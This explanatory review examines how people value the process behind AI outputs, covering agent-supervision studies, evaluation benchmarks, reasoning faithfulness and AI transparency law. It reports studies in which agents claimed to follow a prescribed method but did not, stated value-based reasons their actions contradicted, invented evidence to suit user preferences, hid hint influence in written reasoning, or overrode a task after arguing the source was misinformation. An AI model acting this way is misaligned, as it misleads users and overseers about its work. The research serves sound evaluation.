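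Average prices also hide people who would rather not know. When the lowest possible offer is zero, a person who does not care about an explanation and a person who would pay to avoid it both offer zero. Researchers could distinguish them by offering a small payment for reading the explanation. An indifferent person should accept a few cents for the time it takes, while a loan officer who expects to learn that her bonus depends on discrimination should ask for much more.

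## What people who direct and supervise AI systems report

People at work can rarely buy an explanation separately from the AI system that provides it. Researchers therefore look for other signs that people care about process, such as what they complain about, when they interrupt a system and what they check before accepting its work. Much of this research concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, such as web browsers. An agent's process can have consequences that its output doesn't reveal, such as a large bill or an exposed private file.

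### When an agent takes an unexpected route

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try agents for the first time, though most already used chatbots often. In a one-hour video call, each person thought aloud while doing two of three tasks with Manus or OpenAI's Operator: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

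Participants mostly completed the tasks and liked the agents, but some disliked how the agents did the work. One had not expected Manus to build the slides in HTML, the language of web pages. When Operator did something similar, another participant felt left out and doubted that it would succeed. A third complained that Operator was handing the work back to the user by asking for a sign-in to Google Slides.

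These complaints were partly about results, since people who don't recognise a tool can't easily tell whether the agent is on course. People still rated Manus highly overall despite its unfamiliar method, giving it an average usability score of 90.6 out of 100 for making slides, compared with 69.8 for Operator, which often got stuck.

Some people wanted to see only the finished work, while others wanted progress updates so that they could supervise. Both groups found the agents' logs hard to read because the detail hid the important steps, so some of those who wanted only the result might have welcomed a better summary. The tasks were simple, and nobody's job depended on them. Shome and colleagues also didn't compare identical slides made in different ways, so the complaints don't show how much people minded the method itself.

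### What OpenClaw users write about

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied people who had chosen an agent for their own purposes. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model picked out the first-person accounts and matched each one to the main value at stake, from a list of 21 that included affordability and privacy. It then classified whether the user described that value as supported ("met") or as undermined, threatened or unavailable. Where possible, it also recorded one consequence for the user.

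The value was met in 54.6% of the 73,093 posts analysed. The share varied widely with the consequence that the user described:

| Consequence described | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Success of the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

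The table seems to show that OpenClaw usually does the work but disappoints people in how it does it. But some of the contrast comes from the categories. The researchers defined exposure to risk as harm that a user reported or expected, so few posts in that category could describe a value as met. People also have little reason to write about supervising an agent unless it annoys them. The figure of 29.4% therefore doesn't mean that most users found supervision a burden.

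Going by the published shares, about one post in ten was mainly about "reviewability", which covers whether people can see, approve and answer for what the agent does. About 72% were mainly about whether the agent worked reliably, what it could do on its own or what it cost. Complaints about cost are partly about how the agent works, though. One user discovered that the agent was running up charges by checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled.

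The posts also suggest that users were content to control the agent by setting limits before it started or checking its work afterwards. One user's only rule was that the agent could send nothing without a human's approval. Users complained when the agent asked again about something they had already approved, or asked on a screen they could not see.

The people who posted were early adopters, and Ma and colleagues could not tell whether many posts came from the same person. They checked the model's coding on 400 posts, but the human coders saw its labels before choosing their own. The model was also less reliable for rare categories.

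### Approving, interrupting and correcting

Usage records show what people do, including people who never post about it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve actions automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.)

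Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), though Claude classified the reasons.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. They did this about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code, so leaving the writing to an agent does not mean accepting whatever it produces.

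The logs do not show whether people objected to the result or to the method. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervened. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and had changed more than requested (51%). The second reason is closest to a concern with process, but it is also practical, since overcomplicated code is harder to maintain.

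Developers also differed considerably in how much freedom they gave agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between the eleven activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. All eleven activities were part of software work, so the type of activity might matter more across a wider range of jobs.

People seem to examine an agent's plans more closely than its individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) similarly found that, in about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

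An approval rate of 97% could mean that most requests were harmless. To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as expected if people gradually stopped reading. However, the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also published these figures to justify a new default, introduced on several of its plans in August 2026, under which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action.

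The survey of developers found a similar gap between checking code and checking actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, which was not significantly different from the 67% among other developers. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). This may be partly because heavy users both hear about more problems and face more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

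These approvals are weak evidence that developers are indifferent to process. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of those who answered wanted agents whose actions were limited, observable or reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses, recommends that designers not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. A developer in the middle of a task may approve a command only because reading it would interrupt the work. People can have reasons to care about a process and still not look at it, like Chan's loan officers, who skipped free explanations.

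### Checking finished work

People who look only at the result can miss serious mistakes. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular agent users to judge whether an agent had completed a task correctly. Every run contained an error, either by the agent or by the person who wrote the instructions. In half of the 46 sessions, participants saw a chat window with the agent's progress and final output. In the other half, they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

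Participants recognised that something had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%). In one task, the instructions mixed up which news articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people with the diagram noticed, compared with one of six without it. In another task, an agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates. Two of the six people with the diagram noticed this, and nobody without it did.

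How participants checked the work also mattered:

| What participants examined | Error recognised |
|---|---|
| Neither the output nor the diagram | 0 of 3 sessions |
| Only the output | 1 of 10 |
| Only the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Both, without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Several sources, compared with one another | 17 of 23 |

One participant assumed the task had succeeded after seeing that the agent had received three CVs and produced three rows in a spreadsheet. The participant compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry.

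This is good evidence that seeing the process has instrumental value, but the success rates may overstate how much the diagram helps. Every run contained an error, so a person who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score, and the researchers could not measure how often the diagram would lead people to reject good work. Participants also chose how to check, so those who compared several sources may have been more careful to begin with.

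### Answering for cases nobody has checked

An overseer often has to answer for thousands of decisions and can check only a few, whereas a person who asks an agent for ten slides can look at all ten before using them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read 10,000 scans a year, and the doctor responsible for it rechecks 50 at random and finds no mistakes. The system could still be misreading 6% of scans, or about 600 a year, because a system with that error rate would get 50 random scans right about once in twenty tries (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

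Suppose, in this invented example, that the doctor learns the system relies partly on a mark that only one of the hospital's scanners leaves on its images. If all 50 scans came from that scanner, she can infer very little from the correct readings about how the system will do when the hospital replaces that scanner. Knowing how the system reaches its outputs gives her evidence about cases she has not seen, even if every output she has checked was right. Because past accuracy may not carry over to new patients or equipment, an overseer should be more reluctant than a survey respondent to assume that two systems are equally accurate.

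Developers who use agents can test a program today, but they may have to answer for it later when it runs on data that nobody tested. Many overseers also have to justify decisions to a patient, a court or a regulator, and may need reasons even when they are confident that the system is right.

If this account is correct, overseers should want explanations more when they can check fewer cases. An experiment could test this by asking auditors to choose between systems and varying the share of decisions they could review. An auditor who still wanted explanations after checking every decision would need another reason, such as having to justify the decisions to someone else.

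None of the studies of overseers described here shows how much accuracy a physician, judge, auditor or regulator would give up for a better process. The closest is the study of turbine-maintenance experts, who put performance well ahead of explainability, but an auditor responsible for other people's use of a tool might choose differently.

### Clinicians and other experts

People wanted reasons from AI systems before today's chatbots and agents existed. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tonekaboni and colleagues among those on wanting a rationale in order to predict errors. Some clinicians in that study expected systems that used human-like strategies to be easier to interpret. In later research by Corti and colleagues (2024), physicians wanted explanations in the language of their own practice, with references to familiar evidence such as test results and medical papers.

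Keswani and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues in which dermatologists used an AI designed to diagnose melanoma as clinicians do. Dermatologists trusted the AI more when its explanation overlapped more with their own. They may care about the reasons themselves, or they may be agreeing with the AI's diagnosis, since a doctor who sees the same warning signs as the AI has more reason to think it is right.

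Overlap can also be a poor guide to how useful an AI is as a second opinion. Imagine a dermatologist who misses 10 of every 100 melanomas. An AI that looks for the same signs might miss the same ten. If a second AI also missed ten, but for unrelated reasons, it would miss only about one of the ten that she misses. The second AI would be far more useful for catching her mistakes, even though she would probably find its explanations less familiar and might trust them less.

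Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) measured performance as well as opinions in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight professional sleep medicine practitioners marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. They worked without AI, with an opaque system that gave no explanations, and with a transparent system that gave explanations such as which signals had most influenced the AI. They received the AI's help either from the start or as a check after scoring the recordings themselves.

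When used as a later check, the transparent system improved the identification of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over the opaque one. But both transparency and later checking made the work take longer. The researchers report that participants strongly favoured transparency, but most preferred to have help from the start, which was faster, even though transparency helped them most as a later check. Seven of the eight participants were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes, but that does not mean that seven would have refused an opaque one. With only eight people, a single change of mind would move any such share by 12.5 percentage points.

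What professionals say about AI may also differ from what they do with it. Kraft and colleagues cite research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. They also cite a study by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation affected how much radiologists relied on an AI, largely without the radiologists noticing. A radiologist could therefore tell an interviewer that she wants explanations without being able to say how they change her diagnoses.

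## What the findings mean for evaluating AI behaviour

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to read fifty reports itself and summarise them. The agent gives the reading to a faster helper model and writes the summary from the helper's notes. A second agent reads all fifty reports and produces the same summary. A test that marks only the summary gives both agents the same score, although the first ignored an instruction.

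The test misses different things depending on why the analyst gave the instruction. If she thought a helper might overlook something, the first agent is more likely to fail on the next fifty reports, and the score for this one summary does not reflect that. If she had promised a client that the system would read everything, the agent caused her to break that promise, even if the summary is good.

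### Following instructions about method

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, makes the same point about delegated summaries and introduces a benchmark that measures whether agents follow a method the user prescribes. In the main experiment, an agent had to check fifty files. It could open them one at a time or use a tool that handled them all in a single batch. Shin compares what the agent writes with the log of the tools it used:

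compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the agent claims to follow the user's procedure, and the actual rate is the share in which it does so, according to the log. Shin tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In 60 sessions with the default wording, no model opened the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it, so its verbal rate was 100 percentage points higher than its actual rate.

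These zeros are hard to interpret, because Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files". The agents' promises suggest that the sessions also contained an instruction to open the files individually. If that instruction was weak or missing, the zeros reflect a habit rather than disobedience. An explicit ban on batch reading is a fairer test. Under the ban, models opened about 66% of the files individually on average. Two models reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 70B opened only 10% individually and GPT-4o opened none. Another change in wording, mentioning a next-day deadline, raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 0% to 100%, though a deadline is usually a reason to take shortcuts.

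Compliance also depended on the kind of procedure. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Procedure | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record a rationale for each decision | 97% |

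Shin attributes this pattern to training that rewards models for text people like, regardless of the steps behind it. If so, models should follow a procedure when it improves the text. The 97% for written rationales is consistent with this, but a rationale is part of the output, so that task mostly tests whether a model writes what the user asks for. It doesn't show that the rationale describes how the model made the decision. The 4% for masking personal data is better evidence about process, because those sessions offered no batch tool and the only shortcut was to leave out the step.

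People who read only the agents' text could not tell which agents had complied. Nine raters classified sessions as compliant, partly compliant or falsely compliant, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 compliant ones. Random guessing would probably have got several right, so the raters seem to have been reluctant to believe any agent. Shin also gives a proof that no reader, human or machine, can recover the gap from text alone. But the proof covers only the part of an agent's behaviour that the text does not predict, and it assumes that this part is unrelated to the text, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. AI judges classified 40–53% of the same sessions correctly on average, against about 33% for guessing, which suggests that the text holds some clues, although an evaluator who has the logs doesn't need them.

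The failures were easy to repair, but a developer who looked only at the finished work would not have known about them. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to about 75%, and a single corrective message worked in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it.

### Results, steps and reasons

An agent can also identify what a user cares about and then fail to act on it. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four web agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or choosing a café, on copies of real websites. Most instructions included a value the user held, such as tradition, or a preference, such as vegan food. The researchers analysed 427 runs and separately assessed the final choice, the sequence of actions, and whether the agent's stated reasons matched what it did.

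When the user valued tradition, some agents wrote that they would look for a family-owned or long-established café, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and picked the first result. If that café happened to be family-owned, an outcome score would count the run as a success. The agent's actions show that it never checked for either feature, while its stated reasons show that it had connected tradition with the right features. A developer would need a different remedy for an agent that had not made that connection.

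Discount badges caused similar failures. For users who valued frugality, agents consistently chose the first headphones with a badge and described the choice as frugal, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less. Such promotions roughly halved the number of steps agents took.

The number of steps would be a poor score on its own, because it would mostly reward padding. Runs that reflected the user's value or preference were about 1.8 steps longer on average than runs that did not, but the published test statistic implies that this difference accounts for only about 3% of the variation in length.

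### Preferences that users do not repeat

People don't usually say how they want work done each time they ask for something. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) tests whether an assistant can apply a preference the user revealed in an earlier conversation. In one case, a user redirected a product analysis from market share to who uses the product and how. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a different product without repeating that preference.

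Yang and Liu built 66 such cases from three months of real conversations. An AI judge scored each answer 0 if it ignored or contradicted the preference, 1 if it made only a local or cosmetic change, and 2 if the preference changed the substance of the answer. The average across three models was about 0.63 when they saw only the new question. Adding the earlier conversation raised the average by 0.20. Adding a short statement of the preference, with an instruction to apply it, raised the average by 0.24, which still left it below 1.

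The same additions raised the share of answers with fabricated evidence from 5.8% to 10.1% with the earlier conversation and to 10.4% with the stated preference. In the flagged answers that Yang and Liu describe, the model had supplied the kind of specific evidence the user's standard called for, but nothing in the materials supported it. A judge who scored only how well the answers fit the preference might have given these answers higher scores. Yang and Liu therefore record serious failures separately, so that a good preference score cannot hide them.

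The benchmark draws on only two users, one of whom is an author of the paper, and 52 of the 66 cases come from a single user. The users themselves decided which of their preferences should carry over to new tasks. The results show that models often miss such preferences, but they do not show how common these preferences are or how much people mind when an assistant misses them.

### A condition, a weight or a separate report

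Evaluators who measure process also have to decide how it should affect the verdict. They can make it a condition, so that a correct result counts only if the agent reached it properly. They can add a weighted process score to the outcome score. Or they can report process and outcome side by side and let readers weigh them.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports tests of three models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Completing a task counted as a success only on the condition that the agent also passed six checks, which included following company policy, reporting data accurately and doing what it claimed to have done. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one check. In the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking before the checks were applied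 (68% to 61%), but a lower one afterwards (16% to 27%). An AI judge carried out the checks. When the researchers reviewed all 131 disqualified airline successes by hand, they agreed with the judge in about 94–95% of cases. Because a condition treats all violations alike, a small misstatement of policy counts as much as an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues suggest grading violations by risk.

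A score can also combine a condition with weights. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, multiplies two terms:

score = (1 if the agent achieves the user's goal, otherwise 0) × (average satisfaction of the user's preferences)

The agent gets partial credit when it misses a preference the user is flexible about. The preferences in this benchmark concern products and bookings, but the formula would also suit preferences about how the agent works. For example, a user might insist on approving every payment but merely like regular updates. Approving payments would then become part of the condition, and regular updates would count towards the average.

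*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents one score for correct use of tools and another for the quality of the interaction, which AI judges rate. Its simulated users differ in how they like to work with an agent, such as how often they want it to ask for confirmation. Agents that took account of users' preferences got interaction ratings 7.6% higher on average. Shin recommends reporting process alongside accuracy instead of averaging them.

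The choice can decide which system wins. Suppose two systems each do 100 tasks, with these invented results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 90 | 84 |
| Instructed method followed | 60 | 90 |
| Both | 54 | 76 |

On outcomes alone, A wins by 90 to 84. If following the method is a condition, B wins by 76 to 54. If process has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the scores are:

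- A: 90(1 − *w*) + 60*w* = 90 − 30*w*
- B: 84(1 − *w*) + 90*w* = 84 + 6*w*

A and B have equal combined scores when the weight *w* is one sixth. A scores higher with any smaller weight, and B with any larger one. Reporting the component scores separately does not rank A and B overall, so an auditor could choose B and a marketing team could choose A from the same figures.

### Where a weight could come from

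A weight on process sets how much a better process can make up for worse results, so only evidence about trade-offs can justify one. Surveys that ask people to assume equal accuracy can justify using process only to break ties. Importance ratings and users' complaints about agents don't measure the trade-off either, though the complaints are a good guide to what a separate report should cover, such as running costs.

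The experiment with job seekers comes closest to providing a numerical weight for process. Its estimates imply that job seekers valued an explanation about as much as a reduction of nine percentage points in wrongful rejections (0.128 ÷ 0.014). If evaluators score both accuracy and explanation from 0 to 100, this implies a weight of about 8% for explanation (0.09 ÷ 1.09). Giving process that weight in the example above would leave System A ahead.

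That figure comes from hypothetical choices about hiring, so evaluators could not simply reuse it elsewhere. In the citizens' juries, most jurors gave up explanation for accuracy in diagnosing strokes, which suggests a lower weight for explanation in that setting. Evaluators have even less basis for weighting an AI's reasons, as opposed to its explanations, because Park and colleagues found no detectable preference for advisers with matching reasons when the advice was the same.

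Evaluators could also count one benefit twice. Suppose people want explanations because they help catch errors, and a test measures results after people have made corrections. The outcome score then already includes this benefit. The weight should cover only *w*(*P*) from the formula and any practical value the test cannot capture, such as protection against errors in new situations. The job seekers valued explanations about equally at every error rate, which makes double counting less likely in their case but does not rule it out.

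A condition doesn't need this kind of evidence. When the analyst tells an agent to read every report, it doesn't matter how many survey respondents would have given up that requirement for a better summary.

### Stated reasoning and actual reasoning

Tool logs record which files an agent opened, but not why the model reached its answer. This is a serious problem because people may care about a process they cannot observe. For example, a rejected borrower may care a great deal that the decision did not depend on her postcode, but have no way to check. Evaluators could read the reasoning that many models write before answering, but it may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

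*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses planted hints to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced its answer, and faithful reasoning would include that influence. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

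A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues introduced the six types of hint that Young uses. It found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with 69.7% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, but that is weak evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit and the grading differed.

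Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer before (35.5%) or that an expert favoured it (53.9%). They were most likely to acknowledge a hint from unauthorised access to the answers (79.4%). Someone who monitors written reasoning would therefore notice rule-breaking more often than deference. Users who see only the final answer would notice even less. A rough keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

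The rates also depend on the grading method. A second method put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. It also moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place among the 12 models to first, so a ranking by faithfulness may partly reflect how the models were graded.

Evaluators cannot use accuracy as a measure of faithfulness, because a test that marks only answers would miss much of the unfaithfulness in how a model reaches them. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) estimates how strongly each step in a model's written reasoning, and its final answer, depend on the steps before. It divides this dependence into a part that the logic of the text accounts for, *D*₂, and a part that it does not, *D*₁. The unfaithful share is *D*₁/(*D*₁ + *D*₂). In mathematical problems and multi-step questions, unfaithfulness in reaching the answer was consistently associated with greater uncertainty,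 but its association with wrong answers was weak or inconsistent.

Reasoning can also look responsible while the model abandons the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines tasks in which models had to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning trace contained an argument that the source was misinformation, followed by an unfaithful output. GPT-4o's most common failure was to override the task without mentioning it. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without the original instruction would see a sensible argument and no sign that the model had set aside the user's request.

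Evaluators can get better evidence about a system's reasons by changing its inputs than by relying on its own account. To find out whether a lending system uses postcodes, they can change the postcode in an application and see whether the decision changes. Young's hints work the same way. The method can miss some influences, since a system might infer the neighbourhood from something else.

Evaluators can still give written reasoning marks for being clear or useful. But giving it marks just for resembling a good process would encourage models to imitate one, much as the assistants in ProcessPrefBench invented the evidence their users liked to see. Keswani and colleagues found a preference for human-like reasoning, but that preference does not extend to a system that only displays such reasoning.

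### Valid methods that look wrong

Scoring an agent's steps can penalise a good method because the evaluator did not expect it. The tool-use score in *PrefIx* is the share of the steps in a reference solution that the agent also took. An agent that finds a customer's order through her delivery address loses marks if the reference solution used her email address, even though its work was just as good. Cao and colleagues found a similar flaw in the customer service benchmark they used, where some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. One check accepted an agent that took such a route, while another penalised it for changing the database at all. This problem is likely to grow as AI systems find more methods that evaluators have not thought of.

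Evaluators can avoid much of it by forbidding some steps without prescribing the rest. For example, a customer service agent must not issue an unauthorised refund, invent a confirmation number or claim to have done something it has not. It may otherwise solve the problem in any way, including one nobody anticipated. Most of the checks Cao and colleagues applied have this form.

A list of forbidden steps covers only the harms that somebody foresaw, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss experts' unwritten norms. The approach also doesn't settle cases in which the user has asked for a particular method. An auditor who tells an agent to open every file, for example, may have good reasons that the agent doesn't know about. If the agent has a better way to check the files, it should suggest that method to her before using it.

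## What the findings mean for transparency requirements

A user who wants an AI agent to open every file can ask it to. A rejected job applicant usually has no say in how an employer's system works, so what she can find out about it, and what she can do about the rejection, depend largely on the law. Legislators have passed many "transparency" requirements for AI, but these give different things to different people. Five kinds of duty are common:

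- Notice: an organisation tells people that it uses AI.
- Explanation: it tells a decision subject how the AI contributed to a decision.
- Human review: a decision subject can ask a person to reconsider the decision.
- Human oversight: the organisation's own staff must be able to monitor the system and override it.
- Audit: someone tests the system across many cases, often for bias.

The applicant can use a notice, an explanation or a review herself. Oversight and audits may also protect her, but she cannot invoke them.

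### Explanations under European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

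In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what that information has to include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

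An expert advising the Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice instead required a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied". It said neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because people could not readily understand either. Telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

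The Court's reasoning is mostly instrumental, since the Court held that the explanation is mainly meant to let people give their view and contest the decision. The explanation must also be faithful, so Dun & Bradstreet could not meet its duty by describing a calculation other than the one behind the refusal. But CK could hardly tell if it had done so without outside help. Statements about how different data would have changed the result have an advantage here, because a regulator can test them by running the system again.

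Article 22 has a gap because it covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. The Court had narrowed this gap in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), by treating a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender draws strongly on it. But the article still doesn't cover employers whose staff genuinely take part in each decision. The job seekers surveyed by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt did not value an appeal any less when a human was already involved, so the survey doesn't support ending the right to contest a decision when a human takes part.

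The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights organisation EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, left Article 22 unchanged. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Articles 15 and 22 therefore still apply unchanged in December 2026.

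### The AI Act and its delays

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 13, the company that provides a system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, the "deployer", to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Both articles concern what the deployer and its staff can understand and do, and neither gives a job applicant the right to request anything.

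Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A job applicant in 2028 could therefore face a hiring system that neither article covers.

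The notice rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the markings. These rules help someone talking to a chatbot but do little for a job applicant whose CV an AI ranks, because she never interacts with the system.

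Article 86 would help her more. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, points out that this right covers decisions in which a human takes part, so it would fill part of the gap left by the GDPR.

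It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. The 2026 regulation did not postpone it, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. The original date for Article 86 was 2 August 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. A rejected job applicant could argue that Annex III already lists hiring, but the employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

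### New York, Colorado and California

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. A tool that picked candidates at random would tend to do well on this test, so a good result is weak evidence that the tool treated any one candidate correctly. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

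Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. In May 2026 it replaced a 2024 law that had never taken effect. The new law drops the old one's risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and duty of care against discrimination, according to *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker. The new law focuses on individual decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A company must give notice before it uses automated technology to materially influence such a decision. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then have inaccurate data corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must not simply defer to the system.

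Companies must offer this review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". Rules that the state adopted on 19 November require a company that refuses a review on these grounds to support its refusal with specific evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement. California's regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*.

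The table shows where the main examples stand.

| Duty | Who can use it | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | People who deal with the AI | AI Act, Article 50 | Applies |
| Explanation | Decision subjects | GDPR, Article 15 | Applies |
| Explanation | Decision subjects | AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear |
| Human review | Decision subjects | GDPR, Article 22 | Applies to solely automated decisions |
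| Human review | Decision subjects | Colorado's 2026 law | Starts in January 2027, with enforcement restricted |
| Human oversight | Deployers and their staff | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Audit | Employers and the public | New York's Local Law 144 | Applies |

### Rights that people can use

In the hiring experiment, the option to appeal affected applicants' choice of system more than twice as much as a bias audit did. Local Law 144 requires the bias audit, the safeguard applicants valued least, while Colorado kept a review that applicants can request and dropped most duties that concern the system as a whole.

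This is a good reason to add a right of review to an audit law, but not to abolish audits. In an invented example, a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. If 1,000 qualified women apply, it wrongly rejects 200. If 5% of those women appeal and all win, ten get another chance. If an audit reveals the difference and the employer brings the women's error rate down to the men's, 100 women benefit. Applicants may value an audit less because it offers them nothing personally, but it can find a pattern that none of them could see from their own rejection.

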